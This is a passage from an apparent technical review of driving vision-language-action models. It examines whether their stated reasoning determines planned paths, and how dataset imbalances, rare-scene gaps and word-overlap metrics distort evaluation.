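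Three of the edits changed the decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. Two others deleted the text or replaced it with the same length of dots. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset, running each three times.

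The table expresses the average effect of each edit as a percentage of the camera effect.

| Model and data | Deleted | Dots | From another scene | Rewritten | Negated | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
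| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

Removing the reasoning text changed the paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. The models may plan badly without this text because training always included it. For ORION, changing the meaning of the stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

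Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, with effects 14 to 19% as large as the camera effect. Yet deleting its text had almost no effect. Both results make sense if the text normally repeats information that the action expert already gets from the images. Deleting it would then remove nothing the model needs to plan, while a false sentence would introduce a conflict that can alter the path.

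Manalu and colleagues treat even 19% as weak coupling, but whether it is weak depends on how far the edit should have moved the path. There is no reason to expect a change to one sentence to have as large an effect as blanking every camera. If an edit turns a half-metre nudge to the left into a half-metre nudge to the right, a model that followed the text perfectly would move its path by at most one metre. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres and its endpoint by 2.09 metres, which would be a substantial response to such an edit.

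The same figures would be tiny for an edit that turns "stop" into "proceed". A car at 30 km/h that brakes gently stops after about 17 metres, while one that keeps going covers 53 metres in 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo's plans. The endpoints should differ by about 36 metres, and an average difference of two metres would mean the model usually ignored the edit. The paper doesn't separate the results for steering from those for speed. It would be better to compare the edited plan with the path the same model plans in a scene where the edited sentence is true.

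Subtracting the paraphrase effect can also hide part of a real response. Suppose new wording alone shifts a path 0.5 metres sideways and new meaning shifts it 0.5 metres forwards. The combined shift is 0.71 metres, so subtracting 0.5 leaves only 0.21. This could matter for a model that is very sensitive to wording.

### When the object in the reason disappears

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on the image. They identified the object that a model gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and removed it from every camera frame with image-editing software. After checking the edited frames by hand, they had 425 cases across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. Each model then generated new reasoning and a new path.

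The new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present. This is encouraging evidence of grounding, because many models in this field answer driving questions equally well with blank images. The result covers only single objects that the models had already mentioned, so it doesn't show how often they overlook an object.

The new path sometimes did not match the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right around a truck. With the truck gone, its stated reasoning was to nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

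### Stated and driven direction

The researchers counted how often the unedited text and the path agreed on direction. They took scenes in which the text specified going left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

On DriveLM, AutoVLA's planned path ended on the side stated in its reasoning in 187 of 202 scenes, and the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart. On PhysicalAI-AV, its path matched the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both consistent with chance. For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were one centimetre apart.

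These figures look damning for Alpamayo, but the endpoint may be a poor test of what its sentences describe. Many of the published Alpamayo examples are nudges around a stopped truck or a barrier. A nudge moves the car sideways by perhaps half a metre, and the car may be back in the middle of its lane before the plan ends. On a bend, meanwhile, the lane itself carries the car sideways. After a distance $s$ on a curve of radius $R$, the sideways shift is about

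$$y \approx \frac{s^2}{2R}.$$

At 50 km/h a car covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle curve with a one-kilometre radius, it ends up about four metres to one side of its initial heading, several times the size of the nudge. The paper mentions no correction for the shape of the road. If bends determine where most of the paths end, agreement will be close to 50% even for a model that carries out every nudge correctly.

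The Alpamayo figures are therefore equally consistent with two explanations. The text may be wrong about the path, or the endpoint may reflect the shape of the road rather than the car's movement within its lane. AutoVLA's seven-metre gap suggests that many of its decisions were full turns, which the endpoint measures well. Measuring the largest sideways movement from the centre of the lane would test nudges more fairly. The individual contradictions that Manalu and colleagues found by inspection remain valid.

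The high agreement between AutoVLA's stated reasoning and its planned path does not prove that the reasoning determines the path. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path at most 10% as much as changing the camera input did. The two could agree because a route instruction such as "turn left" produces both.

### Different paths from the same sentence

Even when the stated reasoning agrees with the planned path, it may leave most of the path undetermined. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined Alpamayo 1.5 on 1,181 ordinary driving clips and found only 258 distinct sentences of reasoning. The most common sentence, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared for 245 clips. In those clips, the planned distance over 6.4 seconds ranged from 10 to 208 metres, equivalent to average speeds of about 6 to 117 km/h.

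The sentence could be true both in a traffic jam and on a motorway, so the spread is not a contradiction. But the spread limits what readers can learn about safety from the text, because a plan that leaves a safe gap and one that follows dangerously closely can have the same explanation.

To measure how much the text reveals, Feng and colleagues gave only the sentence to another language model, Qwen3-14B, and asked whether the planned path would come to rest. It was right for 84.3% of the clips. Always predicting that the car would continue would have been right for 75.5%, so reading the text added about nine points. The path stopped 63.6% of the time when Qwen3-14B predicted a stop, compared with 5.8% when it predicted that the car would continue. So the text carries some information about the path. But 36.9% of the clips had a sentence that also appeared with another clip that had the opposite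 outcome.

The planned path can change while the text stays the same, partly because of how the system produces each. The language model's internal state consists of continuous numbers, and many slightly different states lead to the same words. The action expert uses the state directly, so it can respond to differences that don't appear in the words. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered camera images can change the planned path, sometimes into one that leads to a collision, without changing the sentence. A runtime monitor would therefore have to check the path as well as the text.

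### Causal questions and counterfactual paths

A driving model might still understand why cars stop or turn, even if its written reasons have little effect on a particular plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested this understanding with 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes. It classified each visible thing by its effect on the car. At a junction, a green light might be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian on the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked van across the road would be irrelevant.

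The questions ask what is causing the car's behaviour, what would follow if something changed, and whether the car would have behaved differently if the scene had been different. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the causal descriptions of the scenes, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. An independent check of 365 finished questions found three errors, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the results.

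In a separate set of 1,000 tasks, the model reads a description of a change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and must plan a new path. The table shows each model's accuracy on the questions, its average path error for the scene as recorded, and how often its new path was essentially the same as the original.

| Model | Correct answers | Path error | New path unchanged |
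|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.6% | 1.79 m | not comparable |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 1.27 m | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 3.68 m | 24.5% |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 m | 42.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.9% | 7.71 m | 22.2% |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 m | 98.7% |
| UniDriveVLA | 54.9% | 0.68 m | 42.0% |
| ReCogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 m | 89.0% |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 m | not given |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 m | 17.5% |
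| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 m | 34.0% |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 m | 80.4% |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 m | 46.7% |

Random guessing would score 45.8%, because most questions are yes-or-no and the rest have four options. The best of the thirteen models scored about 25 points above chance, and four scored below chance. Across the models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with path error ($r = -0.1$). UniDriveVLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions.

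Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are statistically decoupled, but thirteen models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to +0.5. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether editing one model's reasoning would change its path. Each model's path could depend heavily on its reasoning even if the models that answer best aren't the ones that drive best.

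ORION and ReCogDrive usually repeated their original path whatever counterfactual change the prompt described. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of the tasks, although it answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. Answering questions correctly and planning a suitable path seem to be separate abilities in these models.

However, an unchanged path can be appropriate because the cameras still show the original scene. A car that brakes for a pedestrian mentioned only in the prompt would be following the text instead of the camera images. The setup may also bypass a model's usual planner. The published prompt calls for Alpamayo 1.5 to write its waypoints as numbers, but the model's action expert normally produces the path. If the scores come from the written numbers, they don't measure how the model would steer a car.

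### The cost of driving fine-tuning

Chembu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of four driving models on causal questions with that of general-purpose models from the same families. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below Qwen3-VL-8B, and UniDriveVLA scored 11.2 points below it. ReCogDrive scored 8.7 points below InternVL3.5-8B, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below Cosmos-Reason2. On this evidence, training for driving lowers accuracy on these questions.

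Some of that loss may be due to the format of the replies. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if its program can't find a "yes", a "no" or an option letter. Chembu and colleagues believe this is why ORION scored 0% on the multiple-choice questions, though it scored 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions. Alpamayo 1.5 normally writes one sentence about a manoeuvre, so it may also have trouble with the format. It scored about 37%, which is what it would get if it guessed at every question and the program couldn't read a fifth of its replies.

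A bias towards "no" is another possible cause. Chembu and colleagues found that several weak models did unusually well on a type of question whose correct answer is often "no". Alpamayo 1.5 scored 66.4% on that type and 16.7% on yes-or-no questions about irrelevant objects. Habitually giving the same answer would produce this kind of gap, much as it did in the tests of yes-or-no bias. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the 33.7 points comes from format, bias or lost understanding. The ReCogDrive comparison is also inexact, because its developers started from InternVL3 and the benchmark tested InternVL3.5.

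Chembu and colleagues attribute the differences to the rewards each developer used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training strengthens those that score well. OpenREAD's reward graded answers separately from paths. Alpamayo's reward included agreement between its reasoning and its path, which the researchers think tied its reasoning to ordinary driving and made unusual questions harder for the model to answer. This hypothesis is based on three models that also differ in many other ways, and the researchers didn't retrain any of them to test it.

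One experiment tested the role of the reasoning text in a single scene, with the car accelerating through a green light. It replaced the stated reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. Alpamayo 1.5's planned path didn't change with any of them. OpenREAD's changed only when the images were missing.

This seems to conflict with the 14 to 19% effect that Manalu and colleagues measured for the same model. Their figure is an average over 349 events, however, and could combine large changes in some scenes with none in others. The green-light scene may be one of those without a change. Manalu and colleagues' result deserves more weight because a single scene cannot show that the text never matters.

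### Training on reasoning, and for agreement

Training a model to write out its reasoning could improve its driving even if that reasoning doesn't determine the planned path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Learning to explain a scene might lead a model to represent pedestrians and right of way more clearly, and the planner could use those representations without using the written explanation.

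Tang and colleagues similarly describe written reasoning as a scaffold that developers may be able to remove after training. Their example, OneVL, replaces the written text with six internal vectors. It scored 88.84 on a simulator measure of collisions, road-keeping and comfort, compared with 88.29 for a version that wrote out its reasoning, so it didn't need to write while driving to reach that score. But the comparison didn't include a version trained without reasoning, so it doesn't show that training with reasoning helped. Song and colleagues made that comparison and found no benefit, but they tested mostly in everyday traffic, and developers expect reasoning to help in rare situations.

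Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, looked for a link between better reasoning and better paths. An annotator compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 samples. One version was trained only on examples, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the sideways accuracy of the path most reliably when it also improved the reasoning, but paths often got better when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This is only a rough indication that reasoning and paths can improve independently, because there was only one annotator and the 200 samples were split into several groups.

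Developers can also directly reward agreement between the reasoning and the path. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's developers found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the paths less accurate, and that adding an agreement reward prevented this. Manalu and colleagues' results give some sign that such training increases the text's effect on the path. They describe Alpamayo 1.5 as having the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1, with reinforcement learning added. The effect of negating the decision was 3.1% of the camera effect in Alpamayo-R1 and 18.3% in Alpamayo 1.5. The effect of using a decision from another scene was 2.2% and 14.5%, respectively. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and something other than the agreement reward may have caused the change.

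Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning graded the position and speed of the path and checked that the model wrote its reasoning in the required format, but it didn't reward agreement between the reasoning and the path. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.25, so the rewards they used didn't help, but this is only weak evidence about whether rewarding agreement would.

Foutter and colleagues argue that checking the final decision against the path isn't enough, because a model could justify the right manoeuvre with an invented obstacle. They divide the output into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, followed by the path $a$. With $o$ for the observed scene, they then check five pairs for consistency:

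$$\mathcal{F} = R(o,z_1)\,R(z_1,z_2)\,R(z_2,z_3)\,R(z_3,a)\,R(z_2,a).$$

Each $R$ is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't, so one inconsistent pair makes the product zero. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the product is 1 only if the description matches the image, the tree justifies a lane change, and the path changes lanes. During training, a model called Pinocchio estimates each $R$ and supplies the reward.

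This training raised the paper's own measure of faithfulness by 4% over training that rewarded only agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training on path error alone. Driving performance remained competitive. On edited images of rare situations, the trained planner was 1.6 times as responsive as an existing leading model. That is the most relevant evidence here for the claim that better reasoning helps in unusual scenes, although the scenes are synthetic and another group needs to repeat the result.

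Foutter and colleagues' ideal of faithfulness, in which the path depends only on the last step of the reasoning, is stricter than a car needs. A step such as "change to the left lane" doesn't specify where the lane is or how sharply to steer, so a planner has to get those details from the cameras. A more practical aim is for the text to determine the manoeuvre while the planner uses the images to work out its geometry.

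Passing all five checks also doesn't prove that the text influenced the path. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can compute the path in some other way and still produce a consistent explanation. Manalu and colleagues edited the decisions of the released models. Doing the same with the trained planner would show whether the reward had made the path depend on the text or had only made the explanations match the path better.

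## How the make-up of driving data hides failures

Driving models learn from recorded drives, and researchers usually test them on more recordings of the same kind. A flaw in the data can therefore cause an error and also prevent the test from detecting it. A dataset may have no examples of a situation, its answers may be so lopsided that a model can score well by always giving the same one, or its questions may be impossible to answer from the accompanying image. These faults need different remedies. Balancing the answers doesn't supply missing footage of ambulances, and the answers stay lopsided if researchers only record more ordinary traffic.

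### Situations that nobody recorded

Much of the evidence about driving VLMs comes from nuScenes, which is small. Its 1,000 scenes, about 5.5 hours in all, come from 84 selected drives covering 15 hours and 242 kilometres (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Two cars with identical sensors recorded the drives in two districts of Boston and three of Singapore. Rain accounts for 19.4% of the annotated frames and night for 11.6%. The most common class of object has about 10,000 times as many labels as the rarest.

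The question sets built on nuScenes add text but cover no new roads. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) attaches an average of 91 question-answer pairs to each of 4,871 nuScenes frames, and NuScenes-QA has about 460,000 questions on 34,149 frames. A model could train on both sets, about 900,000 questions in total, without any images from outside those five districts.

A short calculation shows how much a recording of this length is likely to miss. Suppose drivers meet some kind of event at an average rate of $r$ per hour, and a dataset contains $T$ hours. Divide the recording into $n$ short intervals, each with a chance $rT/n$ of containing the event. The chance that none of them does is

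$$P(\text{absent}) = \left(1-\frac{rT}{n}\right)^{n} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-rT}$$

as the intervals get shorter. For an event that happens once every 100 hours, 5.5 hours of recording gives $e^{-0.055}$, or about 95%.

The part of the data used for testing is smaller still. According to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), nuScenes has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The validation scenes last only 50 minutes in total. The table gives the chance that an event is absent from the validation scenes, from all of nuScenes, and from the roughly 1,000 hours of BDD100K.

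| Event happens once every | nuScenes validation (50 minutes) | All of nuScenes (5.5 hours) | BDD100K (1,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 92% | 58% | almost 0% |
| 100 hours | 99% | 95% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.9% | 99.5% | 37% |

Estimating a model's success rate on an event to within ten percentage points takes about 100 examples. If the event occurs once every 100 hours on average, collecting them takes about 10,000 hours of unselected driving.

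The formula assumes that events happen independently and at a constant rate, and that the recorded hours are a random sample of driving. The last assumption fails for nuScenes because Caesar and colleagues hand-picked interesting scenes, such as those with ambulances, animals, jaywalkers or construction sites. For events like these, the 15 hours of selected drives are a better value for $T$, and the chance of absence drops to 86%. It may be lower still, because the researchers also chose the 84 drives from a larger collection.

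Clustering has the opposite effect. Suppose an event happens every ten hours in one city out of ten and never in the other nine. The average rate is still one per 100 hours, so the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that 1,000 hours of recording would miss it. If all 1,000 hours come from one randomly chosen city, the actual chance is 90%. For anything tied to a place, such as a type of junction or a local road sign, a dataset needs more cities rather than more hours.

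### When one answer fits most frames

DriveLM's behaviour questions cover the ego vehicle's steering and speed. Xie and colleagues counted the answers in the validation set and found that the car was going straight in 628 of 799 frames (78.6%), turning slightly in 124 and making a full turn in 47.

A program that always answers "going straight" would therefore get 78.6% of the steering answers right without an image. Balanced accuracy exposes such a program by giving every class of answer the same weight. With $K$ classes, where $n_c$ frames belong to class $c$ and the model gets $h_c$ of them right,

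$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{h_c}{n_c}.$$

DriveLM has five steering classes: left, slightly left, straight, slightly right and right. The program gets every frame in one class right and none in the other four, so its balanced accuracy is 20%. With four classes it would be 25%.

Sima and colleagues tested three versions of their model, DriveLM-Agent, and report steering accuracies of 84.7%, 80.6% and 75.3%. The weakest version did worse than the fixed-answer baseline, and the best beat it by only six points. An accuracy of 84.7% corresponds to 677 right answers. At most 628 of those can be frames where the car went straight, so the model got at least 49 of the 171 turning frames (29%) right, and may have got nearly all of them right.

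The full behaviour question is harder to guess because it also includes speed. The most common combination, going straight and driving fast, is correct for only 23.7% of frames.

The answers to questions about how other vehicles are moving are even more lopsided. Xie and colleagues report that always answering "Going ahead" can score over 90%. They also tested DriveLM-Agent with its visual features set to zero, so the language model received nothing from the cameras. Its accuracy on these questions fell only from 95.6% to 90.7%. On the behaviour questions it fell from 58.8% to 35.9%, so the images mattered much more where no single answer dominated.

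Xie and colleagues found a pattern similar to DriveLM's in BDD-X, a set of driving videos with written descriptions of the car's actions. In most of the descriptions, the car is stopping, stopped or going ahead, and only a small share describe turns.

### Questions that one frame can't settle

Some labels are correct but depend on information the model doesn't receive. For example, Xie and colleagues left turning cars out of DriveBench when a single picture didn't show the turn clearly enough.

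It is hard to tell from a single frame whether a car is turning. At the start of a turn, the car points in the same direction as one that is going straight on. A car seen at an angle may be halfway through a turn or waiting to pull out. Two consecutive nuScenes keyframes would make the turn visible, because they are half a second apart, and a car that enters a turn of 10-metre radius at 18 km/h rotates by about 14 degrees in that time.

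A model's input can lack the necessary camera views as well as motion. Sima and colleagues trained DriveLM-Agent on all the available question-answer pairs, which cover all six cameras, but gave it only the front camera image. When the right answer mentions a black SUV behind the car, a model with no rear view can only guess.

Ordinary quality control is designed to find incorrect labels. Sima and colleagues inspected ten percent of every batch of annotations and sent a batch back for relabelling if too many were wrong. Inspectors working this way will pass a correct label that nobody could infer from the picture the model receives, unless they see only that picture.

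Accuracy then rewards the wrong habit. Suppose 30% of the questions can't be settled from the image, and the right answer to 80% of those is "Going ahead". A model that reads every other image perfectly, and says "Going ahead" whenever it can't tell, scores

$$0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.80 = 94\%.$$

An equally perceptive model that answers "can't tell" in ambiguous cases scores 70%. The higher-scoring model is wrong about every turning car in the ambiguous group, which makes up 6% of the test.

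Removing such questions makes a test fairer but also easier. Supplying more frames keeps the hard cases, and accepting "cannot tell" as a correct answer tests whether a model can detect that information is missing. Nguyen and colleagues do this with paired questions. Their fine-tuned models learned to abstain, but may have done so by counting images.

### What fine-tuning on these answers teaches

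Fine-tuning adjusts a model to give the recorded answers a higher probability, usually with a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each answer, where $p is the probability the model gave it. A model that initially treats the five steering answers as equally likely has an average penalty of $\ln 5$, or 1.61. If it learns only how common each answer is in DriveLM's training set, where 78.9% are "going straight", the penalty falls to 0.80. The model can therefore achieve half of the possible improvement without using the images, and this half is probably the easier one to learn.

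When the image doesn't show which answer is right, a model minimizes this penalty by matching its probabilities to how often each answer is right in such frames. If "Going ahead" is right in about 80% of them, the model will give it a probability of about 80%. Since models usually output the most probable answer, the reply will be "Going ahead" every time.

Fine-tuning also teaches a model the form of the answer. DriveLM's descriptions list objects one after another, giving each one's colour and whether it is to the front or back of the ego vehicle. In one example from Xie and colleagues, software has covered the image with water splashes, and the correct answer includes a cyclist and a red light. DriveLM-Agent lists a black car, two black sedans and a white sedan, which follows the pattern but uses the most ordinary objects. Xie and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from fine-tuning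 on such small driving datasets comes from this answer template.

### Transfer to other data

A model that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should score lower on another. Dolphins, which its developers fine-tuned mainly on BDD data, did very badly on DriveBench's questions about nuScenes scenes. Xie and colleagues call the result surprising and concerning, and take it as a sign that driving-specific models generalise poorly.

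Dolphins scored 7% on the multiple-choice perception questions, far below what random guessing would achieve. Unfamiliar streets alone wouldn't explain such a low score, so the question format probably contributed. The result shows that Dolphins transfers poorly when both the dataset and the question style are new, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform if only the streets were new.

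Sima and colleagues' test is easier to interpret because the questions stay the same. They trained DriveLM-Agent on nuScenes and tested it, without further training, on 1,000 random frames from Waymo's dataset. One version chose a behaviour without earlier answers, another received the answers to the planning questions, and a third received all the perception, prediction and planning answers. A behaviour counts as correct only if both steering and speed are correct.

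| Earlier answers supplied | Behaviour, nuScenes | Behaviour, Waymo | Path error (ADE), nuScenes | Path error (ADE), Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 35.7% | 1.39 m | 2.76 m |
| Planning only | 50.4% | 34.6% | 2.07 m | 2.85 m |
| All | 57.5% | 39.7% | 1.74 m | 2.63 m |

All three versions did much worse on Waymo's frames. Part of the increase in path error comes from differences in the driving, not from the model's vision. A simple baseline that ignores the cameras and outputs the average nuScenes path for "left", "right" or "straight" also did worse, and its error rose from 4.57 metres to 7.98.

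The ranking of the versions also changed. The version without earlier answers was the best on nuScenes, but the version with all of them was the best on Waymo, with a speed accuracy of 54.3% against 43.9%. A developer who compared them only on nuScenes would have picked the version that transferred less well. This is one experiment with an older model, and the cameras changed along with the city, but it is direct evidence that a score on familiar data can lead a developer to choose the wrong version.

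### Rebalancing the answers

The easiest remedy is to change the mix of questions in the test. When Xie and colleagues sampled 200 frames for DriveBench, they reduced the share of "going straight" from 78.6% to about 56% and the share of "Going ahead" in the perception questions to half. DriveLM-Agent's accuracy on those perception questions was 95.6% on the original validation set and 40.0% on DriveBench, even though the DriveBench frames come from the part of DriveLM intended for training. Other differences may contribute to the drop, since DriveBench's prompt requires an explanation as well as a choice. But a drop of 55 points leaves little doubt that the original score overstated the model's perception ability.

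Testers can also leave the frames as they are and report balanced accuracy. This keeps the realistic mix of frames, but the score is noisy when a class is small. The rarest steering class in DriveLM's validation set has 22 frames, so misclassifying one of them lowers balanced accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Rebalancing the training data creates new problems. If developers give all five steering classes the same total weight, one frame from the rarest class counts as much as 25 frames of driving straight, and any labelling error in it is weighted just as heavily. The model will also predict turns too often. In DriveLM's training frames, going straight is at least ten times as common as a slight turn to either side. Developers need to correct the probabilities of a model trained on equal shares for the real class frequencies before using them as confidence scores.

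### Finding rare scenes

Rebalancing can't supply missing situations, so other researchers search much larger collections for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long and recorded with eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22.

To estimate how rare the scenes are, Xu and colleagues ran their search on 6,391,012 miles of driving. Automatic rules and a multimodal language model selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of those. The scenes therefore make up about 0.03% of all driving, or roughly three miles a year for someone who drives 10,000. This figure combines every kind of rare scene, from construction zones to animals on the road, so each kind is much rarer.

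The search rules rely on automatic labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software, so an object that the software overlooks is less likely to trigger a rule. Such objects are among the most useful for finding a model's weaknesses. Waymo added a category of scenes selected by hand, which should recover some of them.

Early results on this dataset don't show a clear advantage for language models in rare scenes. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares published results and finds that path errors are stable for models without a language component and vary more for VLAs. These results come from different research teams and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

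For *Impromptu VLA*, Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) selected about 80,000 clips from more than two million in eight public datasets. They looked for roads with unclear edges, temporary traffic rules, unusual moving obstacles and bad road or weather conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B sorted and labelled the clips, and people then checked the results. In a sample of 200 nuScenes images, roads with unclear edges were too rare to measure how well the model recognised them, which is limited evidence that nuScenes contains few such roads.

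Chi and colleagues then measured the benefit in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that uses nuScenes data to create dangerous encounters. They fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on nuScenes alone and another on the new clips first. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

$$4 \cdot \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the speed of impact and $v_r$ the speed it would have been without any evasive action. The new clips raised the average score from 1.77 to 2.15 and lowered the collision rate from 72.5% to 65.5%.

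The gain was uneven. The collision rate fell from 73.0% to 59.0% in head-on encounters and from 71.5% to 65.0% in side-on encounters, but rose from 68.0% to 70.0% with stationary obstacles. The model still crashed in about two-thirds of the runs. The experiment is good evidence that rare clips help with some dangerous encounters, but it gives no reason to think they are enough.

### Handbooks and simulated roads

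Learner drivers learn from reading what a police officer's raised palm means before they see the signal on the road. *Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to models with IDKB, a dataset of about a million entries from 15 countries. Driving theory questions make up 84% of the dataset, simulated road scenes 11% and handbooks 5%.

After fine-tuning on IDKB, four open models scored between 0.56 and 0.64 overall on its test questions, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. To test whether knowing the rules improves driving, Lu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen-VL to plan paths on nuScenes, one with IDKB and one without. IDKB reduced the average path error from 1.13 to 0.77 metres and the collision rate from 0.61% to 0.37%. Lu and colleagues report a 65% reduction in collisions, but these rates give 39%.

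Knowledge of traffic rules may not have produced the gain. Both models received the car's speed, acceleration and recent path in the prompt, and the copy trained on IDKB also had far more training data. A third copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated material, would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the extra data.

Lu and colleagues' example of sensible slowing for roadworks also has a flaw. The car is travelling at about 11 metres per second, but the printed plan covers only 0.67 metres in the first half-second and then 3.6 metres in the next. The car could not follow this plan, because even with emergency braking it would travel more than four metres in the first half-second. The figure may contain a printing error.

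Simulation lets researchers decide how often each situation occurs. For IDKB's road scenes, Lu and colleagues placed traffic signs from different countries in the CARLA simulator and drove there for about 20 hours in varied weather and light. Sima and colleagues built a CARLA version of DriveLM with 1.6 million question-answer pairs. They chose frames in which the simulated driver changed its decision, for example from accelerating to braking. This avoids long stretches of identical answers.

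The quality of these labels depends on the program that drives the simulated car. Sima and colleagues' program achieved a driving score of 44% on CARLA's official validation routes, far above an earlier program's 2%, but a model that copies its driving will also copy its mistakes. Answers generated by rules are also more predictable than those written by people. DriveLM-Agent scored 79.7 with a GPT-based judge on the simulated questions and 71.4 on those from nuScenes, where people wrote most of the answers.

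Simulation may be most useful for correcting a known error. Sreeram and colleagues, for example, used 320 simulated clips to teach models to recognise a reversing car. The models succeeded on further simulated clips, but that doesn't establish that they would recognise a reversing car on a real street.

### Overlap between training and test scenes

A gain on rare scenes is weaker evidence of progress if the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Chi and colleagues split the clips in each of their four categories 80:20 between training and validation. Of these clips, 11,370 come from nuScenes, which has 1,000 scenes, so there are more than eleven clips per scene on average. Each clip lasts 6.5 seconds and each scene 20, so many of the clips must overlap. If clips were assigned individually and at random, nearly every nuScenes clip in the validation set would have a near-copy in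 the training set. Keeping all the clips from one drive on the same side of the split avoids this.

Text questions can also overlap between training and test sets. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write three new versions of each theory question, and put 90% of the theory data in the training set and 10% in the test set. If they split the data item by item after the rewriting, 99.9% of the test questions would have at least one other version in the training set. Some of the gain on IDKB's own questions could then come from memorized answers. The nuScenes planning test doesn't have this problem because it uses different material.

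Splitting a dataset by whole scenes can still leave the same places in both the training and validation sets. The validation scenes of nuScenes come from the same few districts as its training scenes, so a good validation score shows that a model can handle new moments in familiar surroundings, but not how it would perform in another city. Waymo's rare-scene dataset is better suited to testing performance in new cities, because some of its cities appear only in the test set. Comparing a model's score in those cities with its score in the others would measure how well it generalises, if the scenes in both groups are equally difficult.

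## How language scores misjudge driving answers

Even a well-balanced set of scenes gives misleading results if the scoring method doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but many driving questions need a sentence or two about what the car should do and why. Researchers usually score these answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer, or by having another language model grade them. Both methods normally compare only the text, without using the camera image.

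### Counting shared words

BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr come from research on translation, summarisation and image captioning. BLEU is based on the share of a reply's words and short word sequences that also appear in the reference. CIDEr compares similar sequences but gives less weight to those that are common across the dataset. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, the reference $m$ and the reply $n$, then recall is $R = L/m$, precision is $P = L/n$, and the version that weights them equally is

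$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Suppose the reference answer is "the car ahead is turning left". The wrong reply "the car ahead is turning right" shares five of its six words with the reference, so its word-overlap F1 score is 10/12, or 0.83. The correct reply "a vehicle in front begins a left turn" has eight words and shares only "left", so it scores 2/14, or 0.14. BLEU, computed on sequences of up to four words, also ranks the wrong reply higher, at 0.76 compared with zero for the correct one.

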